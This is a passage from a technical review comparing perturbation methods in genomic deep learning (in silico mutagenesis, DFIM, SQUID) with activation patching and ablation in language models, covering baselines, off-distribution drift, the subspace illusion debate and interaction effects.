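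An average over random sequences can also hide how a motif's effect depends on its position. The protein VTS1 binds its motif when the RNA folds into a hairpin and the motif sits in the loop at the end. Koo and colleagues built sequences that would fold into hairpins and found that the model predicted stronger binding with the motif in the loop than in the stem, a difference that a single average over random RNA would not have shown.

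### Zeros, means and other prompts

In language model research, an "ablation" is a replacement intended to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation copies it from another prompt, often one drawn at random.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in training makes zero a neutral replacement value. Consider a head that adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream on every prompt. Later layers may depend on that constant, so zeroing the head could badly damage the output, while mean ablation would change nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from the average, which carries the information about the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes the average as well.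 The study nevertheless used zero ablation, because the versions of mean ablation it tried barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence only that the model is not robust to removing the heads completely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Say such a neuron takes the value $a$ on the statement in the prompt and $a'$ on its partner. Putting in the value $v$ then gives a dose of

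$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Take an invented neuron with the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner:

| Value put in | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (zero ablation)** | −4 | +4 |
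| **4 (mean ablation)** | 0 | 0 |
| **5 (from a true statement)** | +1 | −1 |
| **3 (from a false statement)** | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing this neuron on the false statement makes its signal four times as strong instead of removing it. Mean ablation works well here because the average happens to equal the midpoint of the pair. For another pair, with values 4.6 and 4.4, the same average of 4 would give a dose of −5 on the true statement, and Ahmad and colleagues observed doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from similar statements has a roughly equal chance of producing no change or a full swap.

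The scale is useful because it shows that two studies can disagree about a neuron simply because they gave it different doses. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, which had two possible answers. With more than two answers, the same replacement can be a different dose for each later component that uses it.

Large differences also appear when researchers replace many activations at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits for a simple copying task in five Pythia models. They then replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit and checked whether the model could still copy. With activations resampled from corrupted prompts, the circuits in the three larger models scored between 88% and 96%. With zeros, the same circuits scored below 1%. Mean ablation gave scores from 14% to 68% across all five models.

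A smaller finding also depended on the replacement value. Under resampling, circuits found using tokens of a given frequency did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on tokens of that frequency. This difference was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. It also disappeared under zero ablation, but this is weak evidence for the larger models because zero ablation left them with almost no accuracy to compare.

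Values from another prompt can also do more harm than zeros or means. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the most important neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with their values on an alternative prompt lowered accuracy more than using zeros or means, because those values push the model towards a wrong answer. This is compatible with the result from Makou and colleagues, who left the important components alone and changed the rest, where realistic values do little harm. The Qwen experiment changed the important neurons, where a realistic value from another prompt is false information.

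### Noise and token swaps

To produce the corrupted run for denoising, researchers commonly either add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing, or swap a token for a similar one, such as one landmark for another.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps in 2023, on models that are now small and old. They first revisited the best-known result of causal tracing, that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with swaps. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

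On the IOI task, noise and swaps also picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda found that after a swap, the name mover heads behave as they do on clean prompts, except that the two names exchange roles. After noise, the share of their attention that goes to the indirect object falls from 0.58 to 0.26, and 0.21 goes to the other name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped prompts but only about half of it in the noised ones. Noise had therefore hidden which name was repeated and also disrupted the later heads that use this information.

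Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever suitable tokens exist. They don't say that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic problems swaps gave the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda mention another problem with noise. If it is slightly weaker than the noise Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to settle the choice by asking how well the model could do without a component. A replacement can do harm in two ways, they argue. It can delete information the model needed, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion measures how important the component is. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

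$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(Y(x,a),\,Y(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $Y(x,a)$ is the output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that is from the normal output. Replacing the component with a constant removes all the information it carried about the prompt. A random replacement that ignores the prompt cannot have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for fixed values, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

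On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does less damage by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that most of what the older methods had measured was spoofing.

Better evidence for optimal ablation comes from comparisons whose results don't follow from its definition. Li and Janson checked the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for IOI and for a task about comparing years. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size did only 29% and 42% less damage than the handmade ones. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the handmade ones did 70% to 85% less. If the handmade circuits are roughly right, optimal ablation gives more plausible results. It also gave different results for factual recall in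 GPT-2 XL. With a fitted constant in place of the subject's embeddings, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, restoring any five attention layers at that token recovered at most 20.2%.

Optimal ablation requires fitting a constant for each component and task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and allows up to 1,000 training steps. A more fundamental limitation is that the constant is chosen to protect the output, so the method measures the least harm that losing the information could do. That is a reasonable definition of importance, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the component failed in some other way.

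### The corrupted prompt defines the question

Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so a component that takes the same value on both has an effect of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that depend on which person the prompt names, but not those that register a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because the model uses those equally on both prompts.

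Small changes to the wording matter just as much. In the IOI prompt "John and Mary … John", the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing the prompt to "John and Mary … Mary" makes the answer John, the first name, so both the name and its position change. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" also makes the answer John, but John is now the second name, so only the name changes. A head that tracks only the position of the answer could show up in the first comparison but would not show up in the second. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the repeated name, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start.

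A shuffle that preserves GC content, like a well-matched prompt, holds some properties fixed so that the experiment tests the others.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

No replacement value is neutral for every purpose. In DNA, the symbol N has its own effect, and every real base is a specific alternative. In a language model, zero can amplify a signal, the mean can be far from the midpoint of a particular pair, and the optimal constant is neutral only for one task and one measure of damage.

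Averaging over many replacements makes the most sense when the question is general, such as how much a motif usually adds to predicted binding, because a single background may contain a second motif and a single prompt may include an odd name. Koo and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with several kinds of background, which also shows whether the choice of background matters. Averaging helps less when the replacements have opposite effects. If half the runs make no change and half make a full swap, the average dose is zero, but no run had that dose, and the average output may differ from the output at a dose of zero.

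Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using one deliberate contrast. This gives a narrower result that is easier to interpret, because the researcher knows what differed. It is also the better choice when the question is about a particular alternative. For example, to find out what a patient's mutation does, the right comparison is the base that most people have at that position, and averaging over the other two bases would blur the answer.

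## Do the edits push a model outside the data it learned from?

A trained network is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. In silico mutagenesis can create DNA sequences unlike any in that data, and activation patching can create activations unlike any that a natural input produces. Such sequences and activations are called off-distribution. The model still returns a number for them, with nothing to mark it as unreliable.

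### How far DNA edits go

Changing one base is about the mildest edit possible. The edited sequence could exist as a real molecule, and it differs from a natural sequence at only one position. Some of the substitutions in a long scan are variants that people carry.

Other edits take a model further from its training data. Nagai and colleagues describe a continuum from single-letter variants, through rearranged motifs and the large inversions and translocations that occur in cancers, to regulatory sequences that engineers design from scratch. Blanks don't fit anywhere on this continuum, because no DNA molecule contains an unknown base.

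A difference between the training data and the data a model later has to handle is a distribution shift. Nagai and colleagues distinguish three forms that matter in genomics:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Covariate** | The sequences, while the rule linking sequence to activity stays the same | Predicting the activity of a synthetic promoter |
| **Label** | The way of measuring the activity | Training on one laboratory assay and testing against another |
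| **Concept** | The rule itself | Applying the model to a cell type with different transcription factors |

An ISM scan on its own involves only covariate shift, because changing a letter doesn't affect the assay or the cell. Label and concept shift arise when someone compares the resulting map with an experiment. Even if the model is right about its training data, the map may disagree with the experiment because the two assays have different biases or because the same DNA behaves differently in the experiment's cells.

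Covariate shift can make a sound method give a false result. Suppose that in living cells the first two copies of a motif each add one unit of activity and further copies add nothing. A model trained on natural sequences, none of which has more than two copies, could fit its data perfectly by learning that every copy adds one unit. It would correctly predict the effect of deleting a copy from a natural sequence. But it would also predict that inserting three more copies into a sequence that already has two raises activity by three units, when the true rise is zero. The subtraction is correct in both cases, but the function the model learned is wrong for sequences with more than two copies, so another interpretation method applied to the same model would find the same false rise.

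The usual tests would not catch this error. Developers often hold back some chromosomes from training and test the model on them, but those sequences are also natural, and in this example they too would have at most two copies. Nagai and colleagues add that similar sequences can sit on different chromosomes, so the test set may contain sequences nearly identical to ones in the training set. A high score on held-out DNA is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate on rearranged or synthetic DNA.

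A one-letter edit produces a sequence close to the training data, but the model may still have learned little about what that letter does. Most training data come from experiments aligned to one reference genome, so for most stretches of DNA the model learns from only one version and has to infer the effect of changing a letter from other places in the genome. Training on many people's genomes gives limited help, because people inherit neighbouring variants together and all human genomes are close to the reference. Nagai and colleagues report that such training improves predictions for the genes and individuals it covers but generalises poorly to others.

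### Why patching leaves the natural range

In activation patching every value can come from a real prompt and the result can still be unnatural, because the combination is new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Let the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius $r$ in two dimensions. Take one activation at the right-hand edge, $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Patch the first coordinate of the right-hand point into the top one. The result is $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

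$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

The patched point lies well outside the circle, although each coordinate is within its normal range.

Not every pair has this problem, since patching between two points near the centre gives a point still inside the region. But Grant and colleagues show that, among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the patched point for every pair and every choice of coordinates. In a box, each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. If two neurons tend to rise and fall together, the natural region is not a box, so patching one without the other will produce some points outside it.

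Patching whole components raises the same difficulty. Replacing one attention head's output with its value from another prompt leaves a residual stream that mixes responses to the two prompts. Overwriting the entire residual stream at every position avoids this, but it can't show which components or positions matter.

Grant and colleagues also measured the drift for three methods in common use:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
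- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, and the rewritten version replaces the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which direction or subspace to swap between two runs, so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

Grant and colleagues tested mean-difference patching and the autoencoder on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS on another language model of about the same size. They measured drift with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud have to move, on average, to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This shows that drift is common, though they stress that conclusions drawn with these methods may still be right.

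### A unit that no natural input activates

To see how drift could mislead, take a tiny network from the same paper. It has four inputs $(a, b, c, d)$ and three hidden units, each of which applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d)
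\end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | $(a, b, c, d)$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, case 1** | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| **A, case 2** | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
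| **B, case 1** | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| **B, case 2** | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| **B, case 1, patched** | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| **B, case 2, patched** | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The patch makes the network classify both B inputs as A. In case 2 it works through $u_1$, which is also active for a natural A. In case 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that, in case 1, the patch had reproduced the way the network recognises A.

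They also show that first moving the patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states removes the flip, and they take this as confirmation that the drift caused it. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, because an average of natural activations need not behave like a natural activation. For both B inputs, the nearest such average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the exact mean of class A, and its score is 0. The correction therefore also cancels the flip in case 2, where the silent unit played no part.

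### Harmless and pernicious drift

An edit can move an activation away from natural ones without changing the output. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Such changes form the null space of $W$. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so adding any multiple of (1, 1) to an activation leaves the result unchanged.

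Even this kind of drift is harmless only for some purposes. Adding (1, 1) leaves the matrix product unchanged but alters each term that cancels inside it, so it would mislead someone studying those terms. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. A patch that works through $u_3$ supports the first claim, because the pathway exists in the weights, but not the second.

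Drift can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the small network, along with a context value that counts towards C. On natural inputs, C can win only when that value exceeds 1.25. After the case 1 patch, the extra activity in $u_3$ also counts towards C, so C wins once the value exceeds 0.75. At a context value of 0.5, the patch appears to work as intended, but at 1 it produces C, which neither the original input nor the intended class would have given. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, so they recommend testing several and reporting how far the patched activations drift outside the null space.

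These examples show what can happen in networks of a few units with weights chosen to demonstrate the problem. How often hidden pathways distort results in large models is an open question. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell harmful drift from harmless drift.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) made an earlier argument about hidden pathways, for patches along a single direction. It starts with a network that copies its input. An input $x$ gives three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The signal seems to travel through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ is causally disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The value $h_2$ is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero.

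Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, then $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching $h_3$ alone gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected value $h_1$ and the dormant value $h_2$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ again. The second patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It adds part of the difference between the inputs in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, to $h_2$, which does.

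Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, first in the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and then in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

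| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **The direction DAS found** | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| **The same direction without its disconnected part** | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| **The whole activation** | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches roughly agree. In the MLP, a single direction in the 3,072-dimensional activation space seems to carry half the signal, but most of its effect disappears without its component in the null space of the layer's output weights, which has no effect on the layer's output. Patching the whole MLP, by contrast, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The null space takes up at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so gradient descent can use many directions that are disconnected from the output.

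The best evidence that the MLP direction is misleading is that Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction that changed the answer after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction cannot show that the trained layer normally handles them. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

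The illusion also affects conclusions about where models store facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed a method called ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model, for instance, puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL such an edit is nearly equivalent to changing activations along one direction, and that this too depends on a disconnected part. The success of an edit in some layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact there. (It may still be a perfectly good way to edit the model.)

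### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so almost any useful direction will have a disconnected part, and finding that part is a discovery about the network's geometry.

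Their main technical point is that the test used on GPT-2 also rejects the plain direction $h_3$ in the copying network. The only part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output through the output weights is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling would make the loss larger, but working it through gives the opposite:

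| Direction | Output when patched whole | Readable part, original length | Readable part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain, $(0, 0, 1)$** | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| **Illusory, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$** | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the test counts more heavily against the plain direction than against the illusory one. With rescaling, it counts against neither. Either way, it can't identify the illusory direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right about the toy example, though for a slightly different reason. The network has only one output, so any readable part points the same way. The MLP output in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish the two kinds of direction there.

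Being off-distribution doesn't distinguish the two directions either. The network produces only activations of the form $(x, 0, x)$, so (1, 0, 5) is as impossible as (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the two directions swap roles if the hidden values are rotated. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two equally real ways. Preferring $h_3$ means assuming that the individual hidden units are the right parts to study. This is hard to defend for three arbitrary numbers but easier for attention heads and MLP layers, which are separate pieces of the model.

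The two groups also disagree about whether the GPT-2 experiment found anything. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failed search. They often see success rates around 85% in their own work with DAS. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper against judging a patch by flipped answers, because several components often share a signal, and one that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it seldom flips the answer alone. Their argument is stronger on this point, since a count of flipped answers misses any effect too small to flip the answer.

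The two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Both accept that the patch changes the output, partly through a direction the model rarely uses. The patch shows that the MLP can carry the order of the names, but the near-zero effect of patching the whole layer, together with the results from random weights, is good evidence that it normally doesn't. It would be surprising if every MLP in such a position contained two strong signals that cancel exactly, though this remains possible.

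### Checks for off-distribution activations

The most direct check is to measure how far patched activations are from natural ones. Besides the earth mover's distance, Grant and colleagues use the distance to the nearest natural activation, an estimate of how densely natural activations fill the surrounding region, and the distance from a flat surface fitted to the nearest neighbours. These measures detect drift, but they don't show whether it matters. A large change has no effect if it stays within the null space, and even a small change may activate a silent unit. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest also checking which ReLU units a patch activates. In their small network, this would flag case 1 but not case 2. In a large model, however, a unit that is silent on a sample of prompts may respond to something rare that the sample doesn't include.

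A second approach compares the patch with another that should cause as much disruption but carry none of the relevant information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, rates its confidence in an answer. They replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. They then restored clean activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break right after the answer brought back part of the confidence, while restoring them at the token after that brought back almost none.

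Drift alone should produce some effect at both positions, but only if it is equally large at each and the later layers use the activation at the control position. Kumaran and colleagues ran a better-matched control, copying the activation at the line break from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between two questions with the same confidence caused only a baseline level of disruption. Every swap inserted an activation from an unrelated question at the same position, so a mismatch with the rest of the prompt cannot easily explain why the stated confidence moved towards that of the question the activation came from.

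Researchers can also reduce the drift while searching for a direction. Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of properties and penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the patches. In a synthetic task, using this loss instead of the usual one cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions found with this loss also transferred better to classes left out of the search.

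The method requires the researcher to know which properties matter and to find natural examples of each combination. The data for the language model contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate them. The penalty also treats all drift alike. Its target is an average of activations, and the ReLU example shows that an average may not behave like any of the activations that went into it. Grant and colleagues say the method lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it.

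As a simpler precaution, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream rather than inside MLP layers. Everything earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there. This makes a spurious parallel route less likely, but researchers can no longer tell which MLP or head the signal came from.

### Only the DNA edits can be measured

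A biologist who doubts a prediction for an edited sequence can have the sequence synthesised and measure its activity. Massively parallel reporter assays do this for large collections of sequences at once, and CRISPR interference can switch off a whole regulatory element at its normal place in the genome. The measurement is informative even when the sequence is far from anything in the training data. Researchers can also add it to the training data, so that the sequence is no longer off-distribution for the next version of the model.

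Nagai and colleagues note that dense sets of mutations are feasible only at single sites or small groups of sites, and that retraining a model on one site can worsen its predictions elsewhere. Training on very unnatural sequences may also help little. Random DNA often drives gene expression in yeast but is mostly inactive in mammalian cells, so most measurements from a large random library tested in those cells would be zero.

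A patched activation has no such test, because there may be no prompt that produces it. If a model outputs "Paris" when activations from two prompts are mixed, nothing outside the model determines what the output should have been. The output therefore can't be wrong in the way a prediction for unusual DNA can. But it may reveal nothing about how the model works on real prompts, and no laboratory experiment can settle whether it does.

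The contrast has exceptions. Replacing the embedding of "Colosseum" with that of "Louvre" corresponds to a sentence anyone can type. A DNA sequence with a blank in it cannot be synthesised, just as most patched states cannot be reached with a prompt. Researchers who want to check an ISM result in the laboratory therefore have a good reason to replace bases with other bases rather than with blanks.

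## What do single edits miss when parts interact?

An edit can stay close to the training data and still mislead, because the effect of removing one part may depend on whether another part is present. The smallest case has two parts, A and B, each present (1) or absent (0), and an output $f(A,B)$. The parts could be two motifs in a stretch of DNA or two attention heads. In one system either part is enough to produce the output, and in the other the output requires both:

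| | Either part suffices (OR) | The output requires both (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both present, $f(1,1)$** | 1 | 1 |
| **Only A, $f(1,0)$** | 1 | 0 |
| **Only B, $f(0,1)$** | 1 | 0 |
| **Neither, $f(0,0)$** | 0 | 0 |
| **Loss from removing one part** | 0 | 1 |
| **Loss from removing both** | 1 | 1 |

Removing one part at a time misrepresents both systems. In the OR system each part looks irrelevant, although together they account for the whole output. In the AND system each part seems to account for all of it, so the two separate losses add up to twice the joint loss. The interaction effect measures the discrepancy:

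$$\varepsilon = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND. The result is zero whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions from A and B.

Geneticists call this quantity pairwise epistasis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same expression for patching and call it mediated interaction. In their version, A is the patched component, B is everything that carries information without passing through A, 1 means values from the clean prompt, and 0 means values from the corrupted prompt. A noising run then gives $f(0,1)$ and a denoising run gives $f(1,0)$.

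Researchers also measure interactions between removals by subtracting the two separate losses from the joint loss. This gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for OR and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND, the opposite of $\varepsilon$ in both cases. Redundancy therefore appears as a negative interaction between parts but a positive interaction between removals.

### Motifs that hide each other

A regulatory sequence often holds several copies of a motif. If one copy is enough to bring a model's prediction close to its maximum, breaking any single copy changes little, so every copy gets a low score in the ISM map. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, describe this buffering as a known failure of ISM. Cooperative binding causes the opposite error. If two proteins bind stably only as a pair, breaking either motif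 removes the whole effect, so the map assigns the full effect to each motif.

The direct remedy is second-order ISM, which mutates two positions at once and compares the result with the two single mutations. Each pair of positions has nine joint substitutions, so the seven-letter sequence TGACTCA has 189 double mutants on top of its 21 single ones, and a 600-base Basset input has about 1.6 million. Testing whole motifs instead of letters takes much less computation, since five motifs make only ten pairs, but the researcher has to know where the motifs are.

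Greenside and colleagues developed a faster approximation, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM). DFIM traces a prediction backwards through the network to give every letter an importance score in one pass. It then mutates one letter or motif, recomputes the scores, and records how much each one changed. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of features, not to its square as it would if every pair were tested. For a 600-base input, DFIM needs about 1,800 passes instead of the 1.6 million needed to test every double mutant.

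To see why the change in a score measures an interaction, suppose the importance of B were exactly the loss from removing it. The change in that importance when A goes missing would be

$$\big[f(1,1) - f(1,0)\big] - \big[f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big] = \varepsilon.$$

In practice, importance scores only approximate this loss, so DFIM only approximates $\varepsilon$. As a result, the DFIM score for A's influence on B can differ from the score for B's influence on A, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the same in both directions.

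Greenside and colleagues first tried DFIM on a network whose rule they knew. They had trained it to recognise artificial sequences that contained both an ELF1 motif and a SIX5 motif (an AND rule), and it did so with 100% accuracy. The sequences also contained two irrelevant motifs, but only the ELF1–SIX5 pairs received high interaction scores.

They then examined a model of protein binding in a line of blood cells, where the transcription factors GATA1 and TAL1 are known to bind together. The interaction between their motifs was strongest when they lay within 20 bases of each other, though some pairs about 70 bases apart also interacted strongly. Similarly, a separate study of genetic variants found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding from as far as 75 bases away.

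Interactions between letters can vary from sequence to sequence, as single-letter effects do. Using a model of the yeast protein Cbf1, Greenside and colleagues found that a T just before the core motif interacted strongly with an A just after it in the 5,000 sequences that Cbf1 binds most tightly. All the interaction scores were low in the 5,000 sequences that it binds most weakly.

### When a curve looks like an interaction

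A nonzero $\varepsilon$ does not prove that two parts act on each other. In both systems in the opening table, the parts could add, with the whole interaction coming from a nonlinear function applied to their sum. Capping A + B at 1 gives OR, and subtracting 1 from A + B and setting any negative result to zero gives AND. Nagai and colleagues warn that apparent interactions in DNA models need careful interpretation for this kind of reason.

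Four runs can't separate a shared curve from an interaction between two particular parts, but thousands of runs on different combinations can help. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced a method called SQUID that fits a simple surrogate model to a complex network. They typically make 100,000 copies of a sequence, mutate each base with a probability of 10%, and record the network's prediction for every copy. They then fit

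$$\phi = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} \theta_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad \hat{y} = g(\phi).$$

The terms $\theta_i$ describe single letters, the terms $\theta_{ij}$ describe pairs, and the curve $g$ describes how the prediction levels off at high or low values.

The curve improves the surrogate's fit even without the pair terms. Almost any combination of two or more mutations in the seven-letter core of an AP-1 motif lowered the network's prediction to near its background level. On one representative sequence, a surrogate that added up single-letter effects explained 58% of the variance in the predictions without a curve and 86% with one.

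Seitz and colleagues next fitted pair terms to 50 sequences that each had two AP-1 sites 4 to 20 bases apart. Harmful mutations within the same site had positive interactions, as in the AND system, because one such mutation abolishes binding and a second has no further effect. Harmful mutations in different sites had negative interactions, as in the OR system, which suggests that neighbouring sites are partly redundant.

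At a site in the genome with three AP-1 motifs, the choice of surrogate changed the conclusion. Without the curve, the surrogate gave every pair of motifs a positive interaction of similar size, but adding the curve made some interactions positive and others negative. The network's prediction fell steeply when one motif was missing and only slightly more when a second was missing too. Without a curve, the surrogate could fit this saturation only through its pair terms. The version with the curve is more believable because it fits the saturation directly, but its pair terms are still estimates that depend on the form of the surrogate, whereas $\varepsilon$ is a plain sum of four predictions.

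SQUID can also show effects that single-letter scans cannot. Seitz and colleagues placed motifs for the transcription factors Nanog and Sox2 in random DNA, 0 to 32 bases apart. The interaction strengthened and weakened with distance, in a cycle that matched the turns of the double helix.

SQUID needs many predictions for each site. The number of pair terms grows with the square of the sequence length, and fitting them became difficult beyond about 100 bases. Seitz and colleagues therefore recommend SQUID for close study of particular sites, such as ones linked to disease, and not for scanning whole genomes.

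The same group later computed a separate importance map for each of 100,000 mutated copies and sorted the maps into clusters, a method they call SEAM (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*). In one fly sequence, they found two mutations that together shifted an AP-1 motif by three letters and left the predicted activity about the same. An ISM scan could not have found this alternative, because it exists only when both letters change.

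### Backup heads and self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues encountered the OR problem in 2022 while studying the IOI task. Ablating any one backup head had little effect. The researchers found these heads only after they ablated the name mover heads as a group and looked for heads that had become more important. Eight heads passed the threshold, and four of them behaved much like name movers.

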